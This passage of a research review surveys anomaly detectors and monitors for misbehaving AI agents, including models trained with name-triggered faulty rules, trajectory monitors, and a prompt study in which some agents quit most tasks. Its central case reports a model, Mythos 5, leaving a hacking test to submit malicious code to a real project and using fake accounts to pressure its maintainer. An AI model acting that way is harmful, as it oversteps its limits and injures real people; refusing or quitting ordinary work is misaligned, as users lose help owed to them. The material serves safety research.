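Another approach is to look for unusual processing inside the model. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another group, such as Bob. They fitted detectors to the models' activations on easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested whether the detectors could pick out the Bob-like cases among harder questions with new names from both groups.

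The Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. Results varied greatly between tasks. On Llama, the average across detectors was about 0.9 or higher for every kind of arithmetic, but between 0.41 and 0.53 for the other subjects. (Llama had not properly learned the faulty rule in some of those.)

This study also tested a normalizing flow, but only on Llama. The flow's density had an average AUROC of 0.581, while a Mahalanobis distance computed from the flow's output scored 0.737. On the addition task, the two scores were 0.475 and 0.994. The gap may arise because Johnston and colleagues trained the flow on the original model, before it learned the faulty rules, but fitted the Mahalanobis distance to trusted answers. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a flow fitted to trusted behaviour would work.

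The detectors also seem to respond to the context more than to the error. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.828 on questions where the correct method and the faulty rule gave the same answer, and 0.790 where the answers differed. Detection was usually easier on an earlier version of the data that used only the names Alice and Bob, probably because the activations revealed the name itself.

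The question-answering models that Johnston and colleagues studied had learned two ways of answering, so a detector had a second mode to find. The CoinRun agent plays as it did in training, so its activations may contain no such anomaly. This last point is an inference, because Johnston and colleagues did not study agents with a proxy goal.

Some newer detectors monitor tool-using agents, but they look for mistakes in carrying out a task, which an agent with the wrong goal may never make. *TrajAD* (2026) trains a language model to find errors inserted into correct sequences of actions, so it learns from labelled failures instead of measuring novelty. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) achieves F1 scores between 0.88 and 0.94 on synthetic tests. F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are real. The paper also reports that variational autoencoders missed differences of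 meaning in agents' plans.

### Would a density have noticed the July incident?

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of AI models when Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project outside the test. It also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. In its reasoning, it treated the maintainer, a real person, as a simulated character.

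Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation with simulated tools. In long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The investigators edited the summary from just before the attack to say or suggest that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, then let the model continue. Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample, even with 16 such edits. About four edits were enough for it to say, more often than not, that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds when asked directly. When the investigators also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

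The investigators suspect that the model's reasoning was biased towards completing its assigned task, but say their evidence for this is relatively indirect. If they are right, the case resembles a wrong-goal failure in which the model pursues "complete the task" instead of "complete the task within the agreed limits".

They computed no novelty score, so we can only infer whether a density-based detector would have raised an alarm. The answer depends on the reference data. The edited summary was probably unremarkable compared with the pretraining data, since most software projects have real maintainers and a plain sentence saying so is not improbable text. A few such sentences would also barely change the average perplexity of a long summary.

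A public software project could well have looked new to a novelty detector compared with earlier hacking tests in which every target belonged to the exercise. An alarm at that point would have come before the attack, so this is the most favourable case for such a detector. But the alarm would also have gone off in many harmless runs. In a larger experiment with 100 simulated scenarios, all eight models often investigated an outside target, but the share of runs in which they tried to deliver malicious code ranged from 0% to 60%. A score based only on the starting situation would be the same for all eight. Some of the more restrained models often suspected that their alignment was being tested, so their restraint may not carry over to real use.

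Mythos 5 attacked just as often without the edits, so even if they had increased the novelty score, the increase would not have predicted its behaviour. A density over actions would also have trouble flagging the attack, because writing malicious code is normal in a hacking test. The attack was wrong because of its target, and a monitor would need information about the test's limits to detect that.

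According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team discovered the incident when it noticed unusual data transfers leaving the research systems. The anomaly was in network traffic, not in the text the model was reading.

### Telling an agent when to quit

In the replay, facts about the maintainer didn't reduce the attacks, but an explicit instruction prevented most of them. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested a more general instruction on 12 language models. The agents faced 144 scenarios with simulated tools for banking, medical records, door locks and other sensitive systems. In each scenario, the user made a well-meant request that left out something important, such as which of several people should get access to a building.

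One version of the prompt told the agent that it could quit at any time. Another required it to quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. A separate language model rated each run for safety and helpfulness on scales from 0 to 3. The stricter prompt raised safety by an average of 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The prompt that only offered the option to quit raised safety by 0.17.

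Individual models differed widely from the averages. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22. Llama 3.1 8B never quit under the stricter prompt, and its safety score fell slightly. The instruction had more effect on the six proprietary models, but it also reduced their helpfulness more. Across those models, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by about 0.10.

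Bonagiri and colleagues had the agent judge for itself whether a situation was too uncertain, instead of using a novelty score. This needs little extra computation, but it depends on the agent recognizing the danger and acting on that judgment. When asked, Mythos 5 often recognized the danger, but it attacked anyway. All the scenarios were designed to be risky, so the results don't show how often the same prompt would make an agent abandon ordinary work.
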